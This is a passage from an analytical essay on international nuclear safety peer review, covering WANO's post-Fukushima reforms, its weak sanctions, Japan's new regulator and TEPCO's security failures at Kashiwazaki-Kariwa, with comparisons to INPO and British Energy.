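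Reporting of events improved as well. The new chairman, Jacques Regaldo, told Dalrymple in 2013 that there were no silent units left, down from about 30 in 2011. Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, later said in an interview for EPRI Journal's *Advancing Safety in a Growing, Interconnected Fleet* (2017) that WANO still occasionally saw a unit go a year without reporting. This was still a large improvement, and WANO seems to have achieved it by paying attention and asking. It did not need much leverage, because one report a year is a small burden for an operator.

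An operator can submit its yearly report and still hide a serious event. In February 2012, during a refuelling outage, Unit 1 of the Kori plant in South Korea lost all AC power for 12 minutes. Cooling stopped for 19 minutes, and the reactor coolant warmed by about 21°C. In August 2012, Felgate told a summer school that the station manager had concealed the event from both the regulator and his own head office. The power loss came less than four months after the Shenzhen vote, and WANO had already sent its members a special report on preparing for a loss of AC power.

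### Head offices, ratings and obligations

At both Peach Bottom and Fukushima, some of the worst faults were at head office, where plant reviewers could not easily find them. After Shenzhen, WANO required every member to have a corporate peer review by the end of 2017 and another every six years. The reviewers look at how a company governs and monitors its plants, manages its staff and communicates. Only eight reviews took place in 2014, but by mid-2018 every member had received at least one, according to Nuclear Plant Journal.

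A corporate review presents criticism to the people who control the money, which should help when head office has refused to fund an expensive repair that a plant manager wants. It is less useful when the chief executive is the problem, as at PECo.

Since September 2014, WANO has also given every plant it peer-reviews a rating, called a WANO Assessment, whether or not the operator asks for one. The rating is a number that reflects the plant's safety compared with the rest of the world's nuclear industry, so it should fall if other plants improve and that plant does not.

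This closely resembles INPO's grading system, but WANO gives its rating confidentially to the company's chief executive, not to a roomful of peers, and has announced no link to insurance premiums. A chief executive can therefore ignore a poor rating without peers knowing about it. Prozesky told EPRI Journal that the rating was meant to make members more accountable, and that he would like to see chief executives discussing their ratings with each other. That suggests they were not generally doing so three years after the ratings began.

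Stricker (2012) told students in *Lessons learned WANO action to improve Nuclear Safety* that WANO was a voluntary organisation but that every member had obligations, and listed 15 of them. Members must host plant reviews, corporate reviews and support missions, and their chief executives must take part in the exit meetings. Members must also give WANO complete and accurate performance data, lend it staff and send a senior executive to their regional board.

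Nearly all of these are obligations to take part. None requires a company to fix the problems a peer review finds. The closest is a duty to "accept inputs from WANO and other Member CEOs" about the need to improve. A company could host every review, send its chief executive to every meeting, listen to the advice and leave the expensive faults unfixed, and still have a good case that it had met its obligations.

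WANO is stricter about the special reports it issues after serious events. Prozesky described their recommendations as mandatory, and review teams check whether a plant has carried them out. WANO issued such a report six days after the Fukushima accident. Within two months, its London office had detailed replies from every other nuclear plant in the world, according to the World Nuclear Association. WANO analysed the replies, sent members a comparison, and followed up on the gaps they reported.

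This was a remarkable response for an association that had recently had 30 silent units. But operators everywhere had just watched three reactors melt down, and replying to WANO costs much less than buying a new set of generators. National regulators were also making demands. Regaldo and his managing director, Ken Ellis, both praised what Dalrymple called the "mandatory post-Fukushima upgrades" for making plants safer and more reliable, so it is hard to know how many of the costly improvements operators would have made if WANO alone had asked for them.

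### Sanctions and the problem with expulsion

The World Nuclear Association says the 2011 reforms came with "sanctions to apply for non-compliance" but doesn't say what the sanctions are. They don't appear in WANO's own account of the twelve projects, in Felgate's list of the changes or alongside Stricker's list of obligations. The association does say that if an operator doesn't act on a report, WANO makes follow-up visits, writes special reports and may ultimately confront the company's board. This resembles what INPO does, but the association says INPO has tighter sanctions because it works within one country's regulatory, legal and economic system.

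It is also unclear who would impose a sanction. The governing board is the obvious candidate, since it sets policy. According to WANO's *Governance and structure*, the board automatically includes the chair of each regional board and the chief executive of the largest member in each region. Such a board might be firm with a small operator, but it would find it awkward to punish a big company whose chief executive has a seat on it.

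WANO does not appear to have announced suspending or expelling any operator. Any expulsion did not last, because every operating nuclear unit was a member in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026). WANO may well have confronted some boards in private, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

Expulsion is a poor threat for WANO to make. Suppose an operator refuses for years to replace its failing emergency generators, and WANO expels it. The operator's licence comes from its own government, so its reactors keep running. It stops hosting foreign reviewers and no longer has to send WANO its data. It also loses access to other plants' event reports, which makes an accident more likely. The generators are still failing, and now there may be no outside engineers who know about them. The IAEA could send a team only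 if the government invited it. The other members can no longer monitor the plant that worries them most, and they would still suffer if it had an accident.

Expulsion from INPO might force a plant to improve or close, because it would put the plant's insurance at risk, whereas expulsion from WANO would mostly leave the plant unwatched. A stubborn operator can foresee this, so it has little reason to believe WANO's threat to expel it.

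The threat of expulsion has some force, because WANO has been so reluctant to exclude anyone that an expulsion would be international news. Banks, neighbouring governments and the public would want to know what was wrong, and the national regulator would have to explain why it still considered the plant safe. An operator that hoped to borrow money or build reactors abroad might fear this a great deal. But the threat's force would come entirely from publicity, and WANO could get some of the same effect without expelling anyone if it were willing to disclose its concerns. It could also use milder penalties that let the operator remain a member, such as extra reviews at the operator's expense or the loss of a seat on the board.

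WANO's leaders have worried more about members drifting away than about members who stay and do nothing. In 2012 WANO listed the "isolationism of some operators" among the risks facing the industry. It also kept TEPCO involved after the accident. TEPCO's president, Tomoaki Kobayakawa, became WANO's president, an honorary two-year post, in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *WANO BGM focuses on nuclear excellence*, and TEPCO helped host the 2026 general meeting in Tokyo. TEPCO has a lot to teach other operators, and it would have learned little from being shut out. But this history does not suggest that an operator will lose its standing in WANO after a serious failure.

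### Whether to publish the reviews

In June 2012 WANO's president, Vladimir Asmolov, called for peer reviews to be made public. He was a senior figure at Rosenergoatom and had served on the Post-Fukushima Commission, so the proposal came from an insider. When Dalrymple asked Regaldo about it the following year, Regaldo said it would not happen any time soon, because "people say things differently when they know what they say is public". He argued that confidentiality builds trust among members, so they speak more openly.

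TEPCO hid cracks, which suggests that Regaldo had a point. Publishing reviews would give operators more reason to fix known faults, but also more reason to keep reviewers from finding them.

His argument is weaker as a defence of keeping everything secret. WANO could publish the date of each plant's last review, or say whether the operator had carried out the mandatory recommendations, without quoting anybody. It could also publish the ratings but not the reports, though operators would probably argue much harder over each rating. Regaldo also declined to share the results of the assessments WANO had just done of its own London office and regional centres. Frankness matters in those assessments too, but WANO was asking the public to trust a reformed organisation while withholding the best evidence of whether it worked well.

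One of the twelve projects was called "Visibility & Transparency", but WANO defined transparency as sharing information among its members. Its only aim regarding the public was to be more visible, through its website, videos and social media. An agreement of September 2012 made WANO more open by letting it exchange information with the IAEA, although the IAEA has no power over operators either. Governments have since gone further with their own peer review. In 2017, all the national reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety became public for the first time. Governments write these reports about themselves, so publishing them is much less risky than publishing a foreign team's criticisms.

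Regaldo's side won. WANO still operates with strict confidentiality, World Nuclear News reported in October 2026.

### Ukraine, Moscow and Shanghai

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested WANO's policy of keeping every operator in the association. Ukraine's plants had belonged to the Moscow centre since 1989. On 31 March 2022, WANO's governing board agreed to transfer Energoatom, which runs all of Ukraine's operating plants, to the Paris centre, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). The closed Chernobyl plant (ChNPP) followed in July. ChNPP said it moved because Russian forces had seized the site and the Moscow centre had issued no statement condemning Russia's actions.

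Energoatom's move was partly planned before the war. WANO's Paris and Moscow centres jointly reviewed Ukraine's Rovno plant in 2017, the first time two centres had done this. World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022* reports that in October 2019 the company agreed with both centres that Paris would handle all its reviews from 2022. That agreement changed only who did the reviews, but the invasion led Energoatom to break with the Moscow centre completely.

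The Moscow centre otherwise continues to operate. The head of Rosenergoatom still sits on WANO's governing board, as does a Chinese executive who represents the same centre. In September 2024 the board passed a resolution about the fighting near Zaporizhzhya, the Ukrainian plant that Russian forces had seized in 2022, and near the Kursk plant in Russia. WANO (2024) called the military activity an unacceptable risk and promised support to both plants, but it addressed its demands to "all parties" and blamed neither country. WANO also committed to ensuring that no member's plant "becomes isolated" from the industry.

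WANO's regional structure made it hard to run from London, but it also let Ukraine leave the Moscow Centre without leaving WANO, and it kept the Russian plants in some contact with foreign operators. The resolution doesn't show how much contact they have. WANO's reviews work best when the team includes engineers from several regions, and the war must have made that more difficult in Russia. If Russian plants now have mostly Russian reviewers, keeping them in WANO brings less benefit.

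WANO also seems even less likely to expel a large operator over a safety fault after this episode, because its board let Rosenergoatom keep its place after Russia had seized another member's plant. This is not a direct test of how WANO would respond to a safety fault, because the invasion was the Russian government's decision and WANO's job is to keep reactors safe. But any operator that expects WANO to value unity above discipline can cite the board's decision as evidence.

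WANO is planning a fifth regional centre, in Shanghai. The Shanghai office is at the second of three planned stages, has 68 staff and is a branch of the London office, according to WANO's *Shanghai Office*. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the members will have to vote again before it becomes a full centre. In February 2026 WANO's chief executive, Naoki Chigusa, said the plan was on track. Shanghai will host the next general meeting in 2028.

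A centre in Shanghai makes practical sense because China is building so many reactors. When the government restricted travel during the pandemic, the office's Chinese staff could still reach Chinese plants to support reviews. But China's operators now belong to several centres, so foreign members help govern the centres that review them. If most of these operators switched to the Shanghai centre, a few Chinese state-owned companies could dominate the regional board that oversees their reviews. WANO would need to keep bringing in reviewers from other regions, which regions have not always done.

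### The cost of ignoring a finding

In the simple model's invented example, an operator without a strong backstop faced penalties of 13, including 5 for embarrassment, so it would not pay 40 for a repair. WANO's reforms gave such an operator no new reason to fear its regulator or insurer, and could only increase the penalty for embarrassment. If corporate reviews, ratings and more frequent visits doubled that penalty from 5 to 10, the total would rise to 18, still less than half the cost of the repair.

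Ratings could do much more if members had to reveal them to one another, but WANO lets each chief executive decide whether to do so. The fixed follow-up visit and the corporate review probably do more at present, because they make a company explain its inaction to other operators. The mandatory recommendations are stronger still, since every plant receives the same ones and a laggard can't easily claim that they are unreasonable. Broader and more frequent reviews mostly produce more findings, which are valuable where an operator didn't know about a fault, as many don't.

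WANO has also made it easier for operators to act on problems. Pate admitted in 2002 that WANO did little to help struggling plants recover. It now collects about 60 performance indicators from each plant every quarter, and uses AI tools trained partly on 35 years of peer reviews to predict which plants will decline. *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends* (Dalton, 2026) reports that the system covered more than 400 reactors by the end of 2025. Chigusa called the system one of the most significant changes in WANO's support for its members. It supplements the four-yearly reviews, and WANO has not announced changes to the ratings. If WANO can send experts to a plant before a small problem grows, the repair will cost less, and the operator may make it without being pressured.

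But the operator still has to want the help. Chigusa described members noticing a decline and asking for support. In 2022, Engkvist said of the drive for better performance, "The members are pushing us. We are not pushing them." That is a good sign for the industry as a whole, but WANO needs leverage over the members that aren't pushing. Prozesky had already seen some of these in 2017, when he told EPRI Journal that some post-Fukushima initiatives remained fragile because pressure from energy markets in a few countries was weakening companies' resolve to finish them.

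WANO may have its greatest leverage over reactors that have not yet started. It reviews every new unit before the operator loads the first fuel, and Prozesky said it will require the operator to correct any shortcomings before then. The company has spent billions by that point and earns nothing until the reactor runs, so even a short delay is expensive. Engkvist said that gaps these reviews used to find had since disappeared. But WANO cannot itself stop an operator from loading fuel. The national regulator decides that, and WANO's objections will delay a reactor only if the regulator or the operator chooses to wait.

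## Japan after 2012: a new review body and a stronger regulator

Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with a more independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). Two months later its utilities set up a new review body, the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI), on INPO's model. Mostly the same companies ran the reactors before and after the accident, so Japan offers a rough test of how a stronger regulator affects peer review. The best evidence comes from TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, where the NRA forced the company to make expensive changes and peer reviewers seem to have played little part.

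### A regulator that could keep reactors shut

The new law was meant to stop the industry from capturing its regulator again. According to Katsuta and Suzuki, in *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima*, the NRA sits under the environment ministry but takes no orders from it. Its five commissioners must declare any donations from nuclear businesses. Nobody who has worked for such a business in the past three years can join the staff, and staff can't move to a government office that promotes nuclear power. The NRA also holds its meetings in public and streams them.

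The regulator's most important new power is back-fitting, which requires existing reactors to meet the latest standards as well as those in force when they were licensed. The standards of July 2013 require defences against tsunamis, preparations for severe accidents, and a second control room at least 100 metres from the main building in case of a terrorist attack. By July 2016 the bill for upgrades had reached about $33 billion, and utilities had decided to close six ageing or low-output plants because upgrading them wasn't worth the cost. WANO has never got its members to make comparable changes.

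This power was easier to use because every reactor in the country soon stood idle, and none could restart without the NRA's approval. The NRA could enforce its standards by withholding approval, without having to justify shutting a plant that people relied on for electricity. Two running reactors at Sendai also had to stop because they did not comply with the new rules, according to Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*.

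The NRA was much weaker at checking the day-to-day running of plants. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that its inspectors spent 168 hours a year at each plant, compared with about 2,000 in the United States, and had only two weeks of basic training. In terms of the simple model, the NRA was almost certain to act on a fault in a plant's tsunami defences, because it had to approve them before a restart. But it had little chance of noticing careless maintenance, so operators had less reason to fear the consequences.

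This changed partly because of a peer review of the NRA. Japan had largely ignored a 2008 IAEA review that found its inspection system inadequate. Kasagawa (2024), an NRA official, describes how another IAEA team recommended changes to inspections in January 2016. This time Japan acted, and a new inspection programme took full effect in April 2020. The IAEA had no more power over Japan in 2016 than in 2008, but the government now had to answer for the Fukushima accident. Japan therefore had a strong regulator of day-to-day operations from about 2020, rather than from 2012.

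### What JANSI took from INPO

JANSI replaced the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute (JANTI), whose reviews before the accident had mostly covered routine operations. Makoto Yagi, chairman of the utilities' federation, spoke of "insufficient efforts in the past" when he announced the new body, according to World Nuclear News' *Japanese industry bolsters nuclear safety cooperation*.

JANSI (2013) described methods close to INPO's. A team spends about two weeks at a plant, holds an exit meeting about two months later and returns after two years. JANSI also assigns each plant a senior representative, who visits regularly to check its progress. Only JANSI's chairman can approve its technical findings, a rule meant to keep the operators from softening them. An advisory group that includes executives from WANO and EDF comments on JANSI's work.

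JANSI planned to bring all the operators' chief executives together about four times a year, whereas INPO holds its grading session only once a year. JANSI's chairman would give the executives his recommendations directly and ask them to commit to improvements in front of one another, which JANSI calls "peer pressure". Japan has only about ten nuclear utilities, and they had just seen one company's accident lead to the closure of everyone's reactors. If peer pressure can work without help from a regulator, it should have had a good chance in Japan.

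But JANSI's plan left out much of what pushes plants to act on INPO's findings. It mentioned no plant grades, no insurer that would charge more after a bad review, and no arrangement for the NRA's inspectors to read the reports. JANSI was five months old when it presented the plan, so it may have added some of these later. An insurance link would have been the hardest to copy, because it depends on an insurer that wants to use the reviews.

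JANSI's reviewers also had fewer operating reactors to observe than INPO's. *Importance of world's sharing the lessons of the accident* (Regaldo, 2013) reports that 48 reactors were still shut in April 2013. WANO planned special reviews for plants that had been shut for a long time or were about to restart, and brought more experts from other regions to its Tokyo centre.

### Broken detectors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

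TEPCO applied in September 2013 to restart units 6 and 7, the newest of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's seven reactors. The NRA approved their safety upgrades in 2017. Running the two units would add about 100 billion yen ($700 million) a year to TEPCO's earnings, according to World Nuclear News' *NRA lifts ban on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa fuel activities*. TEPCO therefore had a strong reason to satisfy the regulator.

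On 20 September 2020, an operator who couldn't find his ID card took a colleague's from a locker. He gave a false identity at several gates, had his own biometric data registered in place of his colleague's, and reached the main control room. Two guards thought he didn't look like the photograph but let him pass. TEPCO discovered this the next day and told the NRA, but didn't tell the public until January 2021, after journalists had reported it.

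Later that month, a contractor accidentally damaged an intruder detector. The NRA told TEPCO to check its other detectors, and TEPCO reported that 15 had failed. TEPCO said it was covering the gaps in other ways, such as with cameras. The NRA judged that the cover was inadequate at 10 of the 15 places, and had been for more than 30 days at six of them. Inspectors went to the plant and raised the count of failed detectors to 16.

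In March the NRA gave the failures its worst rating, red, for the first time. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the commissioners discussed revoking TEPCO's licence to operate the plant or halting the plant for up to a year. Instead, on 14 April 2021, they ordered TEPCO not to move nuclear fuel at the site, which prevented it from loading fuel and restarting the reactors.

An accident and the NRA's question had exposed the broken detectors. TEPCO appointed a committee of outsiders to examine the case, and the committee's chronology does not mention WANO or JANSI. But the NRA had missed the problem as well. TEPCO had told it about each failure by email or fax and had sent it monthly written reports, which included the measures TEPCO was using in place of the broken detectors. When the NRA did not respond, TEPCO's security staff assumed that there was no problem, according to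 TEPCO's *Summary of the Improvement Action Report on Unauthorized ID Card Use* (2021).

Several others had noticed problems. From about the start of 2019, some guards doubted that they could properly monitor so many camera screens. The maintenance contractor had warned TEPCO's head office that equipment quality might suffer as TEPCO cut back its contracts. Internal auditors had recorded that some repairs were taking a long time, but they knew little about security and did not ask the plant to do anything about the delays.

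TEPCO saved little money by letting the detectors decay. Its annual payments for leased security equipment fell by about 1.2 billion yen between 2015 and 2020, but it spent some of that on buying equipment instead. The saving was at most about 1 per cent of what the two reactors could earn in a year. By September 2021, TEPCO was restoring every failed detector within a day. If its executives had understood the risk in 2019, they would surely have paid for the repairs. They needed somebody to find the problem and explain why it mattered, which peer review is supposed to do well.

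### What the peer reviewers contributed

The reviewers had a reasonable excuse for missing the broken detectors. TEPCO kept its security information secret even from most of its own staff, so engineers visiting from other companies are unlikely to have seen it. They might have been much better at finding a neglected cooling pump. Long repairs also became common only from 2019, so an IAEA team that reviewed operational safety at units 6 and 7 in 2015 and returned in 2017 came too early to see the worst of them.

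It is harder to excuse WANO and JANSI for the state of TEPCO's organisation, because both had had time to notice it. By 2020, WANO had done a corporate peer review of TEPCO, and JANSI had existed for eight years. The outside committee surveyed TEPCO's nuclear staff about five weaknesses that had contributed to earlier scandals. For each weakness, only about 30 to 50 per cent of respondents said it had been absent at the time of the security failures. The committee also found that people at the plant still struggled to speak frankly, and that some thought a practice was acceptable if the regulator had not objected to it. TEPCO's staff had taken much the same attitude to government inspectors before 2011.

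They may have noticed and pressed TEPCO in private. WANO did help the internal oversight office that TEPCO created in 2013 to check on its own plants. In WANO's *TEPCO strengthens its independent nuclear safety oversight*, the office's former head, Takashi Sato, said that its work with WANO had exposed gaps in its training and reporting. But his office had sought that advice, so the example is weak evidence of whether WANO could have influenced managers who did not want to hear it.

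TEPCO made more use of its peers after the NRA's order. It compared its repair times with those of other utilities and found that repairs at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa took far longer. It also arranged mutual reviews with other companies and used them to work out what had gone wrong. JANSI could have made the same comparison earlier if operators had been willing to share the figures. PECo had also given INPO much better access after the NRC shut Peach Bottom.

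### Lifting the order and restarting unit 6

In April 2022 the NRA told TEPCO to redo part of its first analysis of the causes, which had looked for weaknesses among senior managers and the security department but not among the plant's other staff. In May 2023 the NRA decided that TEPCO had dealt with 23 of 27 points and kept the order in force because of the other four, according to TEPCO's *IDカード不正使用および核物質防護設備の機能の一部喪失に関わる原因分析再検証・改善措置実施報告書* (2023). The four included whether the improvements would last.

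TEPCO rebuilt its security equipment, moved some head office functions closer to the plant and created a security monitoring office that reports directly to the president. It also let contractors file their own reports of problems. The NRA's chairman visited the plant and its commissioners questioned TEPCO's president before deciding. The NRA lifted the order on 27 December 2023, after 32 months, and told TEPCO to keep checking that its efforts had not slackened.

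By then inspectors had spent 4,268 person-hours on the case. That is about 25 years of ordinary inspections at the 2016 rate of 168 hours a year, assuming that figure also counts person-hours. JANSI had about 140 staff in 2013 to cover the whole country, so it could hardly have given one plant this much attention, even if TEPCO had welcomed it.

TEPCO then had to wait for Niigata Prefecture's consent, which utilities still seek although the law does not require it. Before agreeing, the prefecture sought assurances from the national government on seven points, including shelters and evacuation roads. Unit 6 restarted in early 2026. In mid-November it was running, while the other six reactors were still shut. In late November, TEPCO disclosed that builders had found uneven concrete in the anti-terrorism facilities for units 6 and 7. Delays to that work will put back unit 7's start by more than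 a year, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026).

The plant's security problems have also continued, though in a milder form. A head office employee with security responsibilities copied secret documents without permission and took them home. The NRA began extra inspections over this in March 2026 and had not finished them by November. In February, an operator who had left the control room without his ID card got stuck at a gate, and a colleague let him out with his own card. The gate should not have opened, but gates at the plant had been failing in this way since about 2016. The lease on the system ended in 2018, and the manufacturer stopped repairing it in 2020. TEPCO made no firm plan to replace it and kept it running with spare parts, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発で同僚のIDカード使い退域、新潟県が東電に要請 ゲート不具合は2016年頃から* (2026).

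This closely resembles what happened to the detectors, and the gates kept failing throughout the NRA's long investigation. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said in November 2026 that he did not see a common cause behind the recent incidents. The next day Niigata asked TEPCO to look for one. The prefecture seems right to ask, since even a 32-month ban did not lead TEPCO to deal with ageing equipment a few gates away.

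One of the recent cases shows a more modest benefit of learning from peers. In August 2026, a contract worker was checking records because another operator had made a similar mistake. The worker found that an employee's security clearance had expired and that the employee had since entered a protected area 15 times. TEPCO could correct the error easily, and nobody had to threaten the company.

### Did the NRA strengthen peer review or overshadow it?

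A strong regulator can make operators less interested in doing more than it asks. Kazuto Suzuki, who chaired a ten-year inquiry into the Fukushima accident, compares the NRA to a teacher who sets homework. He argues in *Creating the "shape of this country"* that operators spend their resources on completing it and then believe their plants are safe. Operators' executives told the inquiry that once a company had met certain requirements, neither it nor the NRA saw a need for further effort. TEPCO's security staff similarly took the NRA's silence as approval. Such a company can easily put off JANSI's advice to aim higher than the rules require.

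The NRA's openness may still leave JANSI a useful role. The NRA insisted on holding discussions with operators in public to avoid any suspicion of collusion. Suzuki thinks this makes it very hard for companies to speak frankly or suggest better ways of meeting a rule. They could do so at JANSI, among others who run similar plants, which would help with problems that operators already want to solve.

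The NRA's new inspections should also give JANSI more leverage, much as the NRC's give INPO, and since 2021 the chief executive of every Japanese nuclear operator has known how much an unrepaired fault can cost. But it is hard to tell whether JANSI has gained leverage. It would need to show that operators now accept expensive recommendations they used to refuse, and the public record of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa contains no example. On that evidence, the NRA has so far done more to overshadow peer review than to strengthen it.

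Public opinion and the courts also changed after the accident. In a poll that Katsuta and Suzuki cite, the share of people who considered nuclear power necessary fell from 49 per cent in 2010 to 16 per cent in 2011. Courts became more willing to intervene, and by early 2017 an injunction had stopped two reactors that the NRA had approved. Utilities now had to satisfy judges and neighbours as well as the regulator, so they would probably have spent some of the same money on safety even under a weaker NRA. Local politicians had enough power to keep TEPCO waiting for two years after the NRA lifted its order.

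The accident left TEPCO unable to compensate victims without help, and in 2012 a state-backed fund took a majority of its voting shares. The government therefore had a financial interest in restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, but the NRA kept the plant shut. Doing so would probably have been much harder for NISA, which belonged to the energy ministry.

But the plant was already idle when the NRA issued its order, so the order did not reduce the electricity supply. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that Unit 6 now supplies power during a global oil crisis and that the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wants more reactors to restart. If inspectors found another red-rated fault today, the NRA would have to decide whether to shut down a reactor that the government wants to keep running.

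## Is the missing regulator the main reason?

The NRA made TEPCO rebuild its security at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and peer reviewers seem to have played little part. That fits the idea that peer review is weak without a regulator behind it. But INPO has other advantages over WANO, and some operators have let their plants decline even under a capable regulator. The lack of a dependable regulator is probably the main reason WANO can't get a reluctant operator to pay for an expensive change. It doesn't explain well why reviewers miss faults, or why an operator that accepts their criticism may still take years to act.

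### Five cases compared

In each of these cases an operator put off a change or was slow to make it.

| Case | National regulator | Insurance tied to reviews | Rating | Who knew the findings | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom (INPO), 1984–88 | Strong | Yes | Lowest grade, twice | Company and insurer; later the directors and the NRC | Little changed until the NRC shut the plant; then the top executives left |
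| Chernobyl unit 3 (WANO), late 1990s | No known part | None known | Optional | Operator; the IAEA got a summary, and G7 safety officials heard of it | Closed in 2000 under an earlier agreement |
| British Energy (WANO), 2001–03 | Capable | None known | Optional | Company; the regulator heard the main points | Company agreed with the criticism but improved slowly |
| Fukushima Daiichi (WANO), to 2011 | Had legal powers but rarely pressed | None known | Optional | Company | TEPCO put off tsunami defences; no sign that reviewers raised them |
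| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa (WANO and JANSI), 2020–23 | Strong | None known | WANO rating, for the chief executive only | Company | TEPCO rebuilt its security during a 32-month ban on moving fuel |

In the table, reluctant companies made large changes only at Peach Bottom and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and in both cases a regulator was keeping the reactors shut. But confidential reviews mostly come to light after something has gone wrong, so the table may leave out successes that never became public.

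INPO had a strong regulator, an insurer, grades and the attention of chief executives all at once, so a table like this can't show which mattered most, and each rival explanation needs its own test.

### Chief executives, insurers, one country and state owners

A peer review body that has the attention of chief executives may not need anyone else to enforce its findings, because a chief executive can approve a repair or replace a manager the same day. Michael Morris of American Electric Power saw the involvement of chief executives as the key to INPO's success. He told Claims Journal in 2010 that he always knew what was going on at the company's Cook nuclear plant, but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units. When INPO's chief executive calls, he said, "you call him back immediately". Jim von Suskil, who was responsible for nuclear oversight at NRG Energy, described chief executives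 challenging one another over their decisions and results.

The contrast between Cook and the coal plants is weaker evidence than it looks. A coal-fired unit can't melt down and the NRC doesn't regulate it, so Morris had other reasons to watch Cook more closely. PECo's chief executive attended INPO's exit meetings and answered its letters himself, but he still did not fix Peach Bottom. Involving chief executives ensures that the right person hears the criticism, but they may disagree with it or decide that the repair costs too much.

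Devanney, who blogs against the present system of nuclear regulation, makes the boldest case for insurance. He argues that after Three Mile Island the utilities realised that the Price-Anderson Act had made them one another's insurers, and that they set up INPO to protect themselves. He thinks the plants would run no worse without the NRC. He describes a manager at a university research reactor who worried far more about the insurers' inspectors than about the NRC's. One reader, who had evidently worked at a plant, commented that staff would "bend over backwards to please INPO" but would fight the NRC when they thought they were right.

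The history doesn't fit this very well. When the utilities founded INPO in 1979, each reactor's share of the bill for another company's accident was only $5 million. The utilities had stronger reasons to act, since Three Mile Island had badly damaged public confidence and a presidential commission had just told them to police themselves. At Peach Bottom, the link between INPO's reports and PECo's insurance did not make the company change. The staff who were keen to please INPO also worked under the NRC, so we can't infer from their behaviour what they would do without it.

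INPO also has an easier job than WANO. Its members share a language, a regulator and a legal system, and their chief executives meet regularly. In WANO, an Argentine and a South Korean executive have much less reason to care about each other's opinions than two American executives do. The Argentine and the South Korean may never meet again, and neither is likely to need the other's staff in a crisis.

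Japan offers a partial test, because JANSI's members, like INPO's, share a language and a regulator. JANSI is not publicly known to have persuaded a member to make an expensive change it opposed, so working within a single country does not seem to give a review body much leverage by itself.

State ownership might matter more than the missing regulator, although TEPCO was a private company when it put off its tsunami defences. A state-owned operator has less to fear from bankruptcy or an insurer, and the government that owns it can pressure the regulator. INPO's board consists mostly of its members' chief executives, so the difference may not be explained by WANO's regional boards being full of executives from the companies under review.

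A publicly owned utility can also take very costly steps after a critical review. In the 1990s, Ontario Hydro, owned by the Canadian province, commissioned a review of all its nuclear plants and published the full text. Wahlström and colleagues report that the review led to "the dramatic decision" to shut several of the plants for extended periods. Ontario Hydro had asked for the review, so the case doesn't show leverage over an unwilling operator. But it suggests that who commissions a review, and who reads it, can matter more than who owns the plant.

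State ownership therefore better explains why WANO began without any power to punish its members than how particular operators behaved later. A private operator that joined later could take advantage of the same weakness.

### British Energy and the limits of a capable regulator

British Energy was a private company that ran eight nuclear stations and supplied about a fifth of the United Kingdom's electricity. It requested a WANO corporate review, and in July 2001 became the first operator outside North America to have one. According to WANO, INPO had done 119 such reviews by 2003, so American head offices had been receiving this kind of criticism for years.

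David Gilchrist, who ran the company's power stations, described the result to some 380 executives from 34 countries at WANO's 2003 meeting in Berlin. The areas needing improvement were "just about everything", Nuclear Engineering International reported. Head office had not made it clear throughout the company that nuclear safety came first. The stations were in poor condition, which made them less reliable, and managers did not use lessons from earlier events to prevent repeats. Gilchrist said performance at home had been declining while colleagues were travelling to help North Americans run their plants.

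The reviewers came back in June 2003 and found that British Energy was working on the right problems but not seeing much improvement. WANO's magazine described this as "strong on strategy, weak on deployment". Gilchrist himself called the progress "unacceptably slow".

Britain had an active nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate. It audited British Energy in 1999, after the company cut its staff, and made 103 recommendations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *The strategy of closure*. The inspectorate also knew something of WANO's findings. In March 2003 an MP asked what the government made of the company's safety after the WANO review. According to Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament, the minister, Brian Wilson, replied that the inspectorate respected the review's confidentiality, but that he understood British Energy had briefed it on the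 main recommendations. He added that the inspectorate would expect to hear about any resulting changes that affected safety.

If a capable regulator were enough, British Energy should have moved faster. It was running out of money, but that probably does not explain the whole delay. British Energy stated in its annual filing that it had asked the government for immediate financial support in September 2002, and by February 2003 it had a standstill agreement with creditors while it tried to restructure. The review came 14 months before that request. Falling revenue may have made repairs harder to pay for even then, but the company could have clarified its lines of authority without spending much.

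The simple model of when an operator fixes a fault assumes that a company can make a repair as soon as it decides to. British Energy had asked for the criticism and agreed with it, and many of the repairs would have increased its output. But it seems to have lacked people who knew how to turn a plan into better work at the stations. After the follow-up visit, it brought in experienced nuclear operators to work alongside its managers and put four people with nuclear experience on its board. INPO's members had long lent staff to struggling plants, while WANO did little of this at the time. Lending British Energy experienced staff in 2001 might have done more good than a stricter regulator.

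Near-insolvency also weakens a regulator's threat. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is still worth, so if it is close to collapse, a shutdown costs them little and L in the model is small. The government also had to worry about losing a fifth of the country's electricity. A regulator could still have closed one dangerous station, but a threat to close several for poor management would have been hard to believe.

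### Davis-Besse and Paks

Neither INPO nor the NRC prevented the corrosion at Davis-Besse, which shows that a regulatory backstop helps little if nobody recognises the fault. The plant ran at 99.7 per cent of capacity in 2001, and its reputation was so good that staff from other plants came to study it. Meanwhile, workers had gone from changing a radiation monitor's filters once a month to every day. An outsider might well have asked why, but the quality assurance staff who should have challenged the plant's managers had lost their influence.

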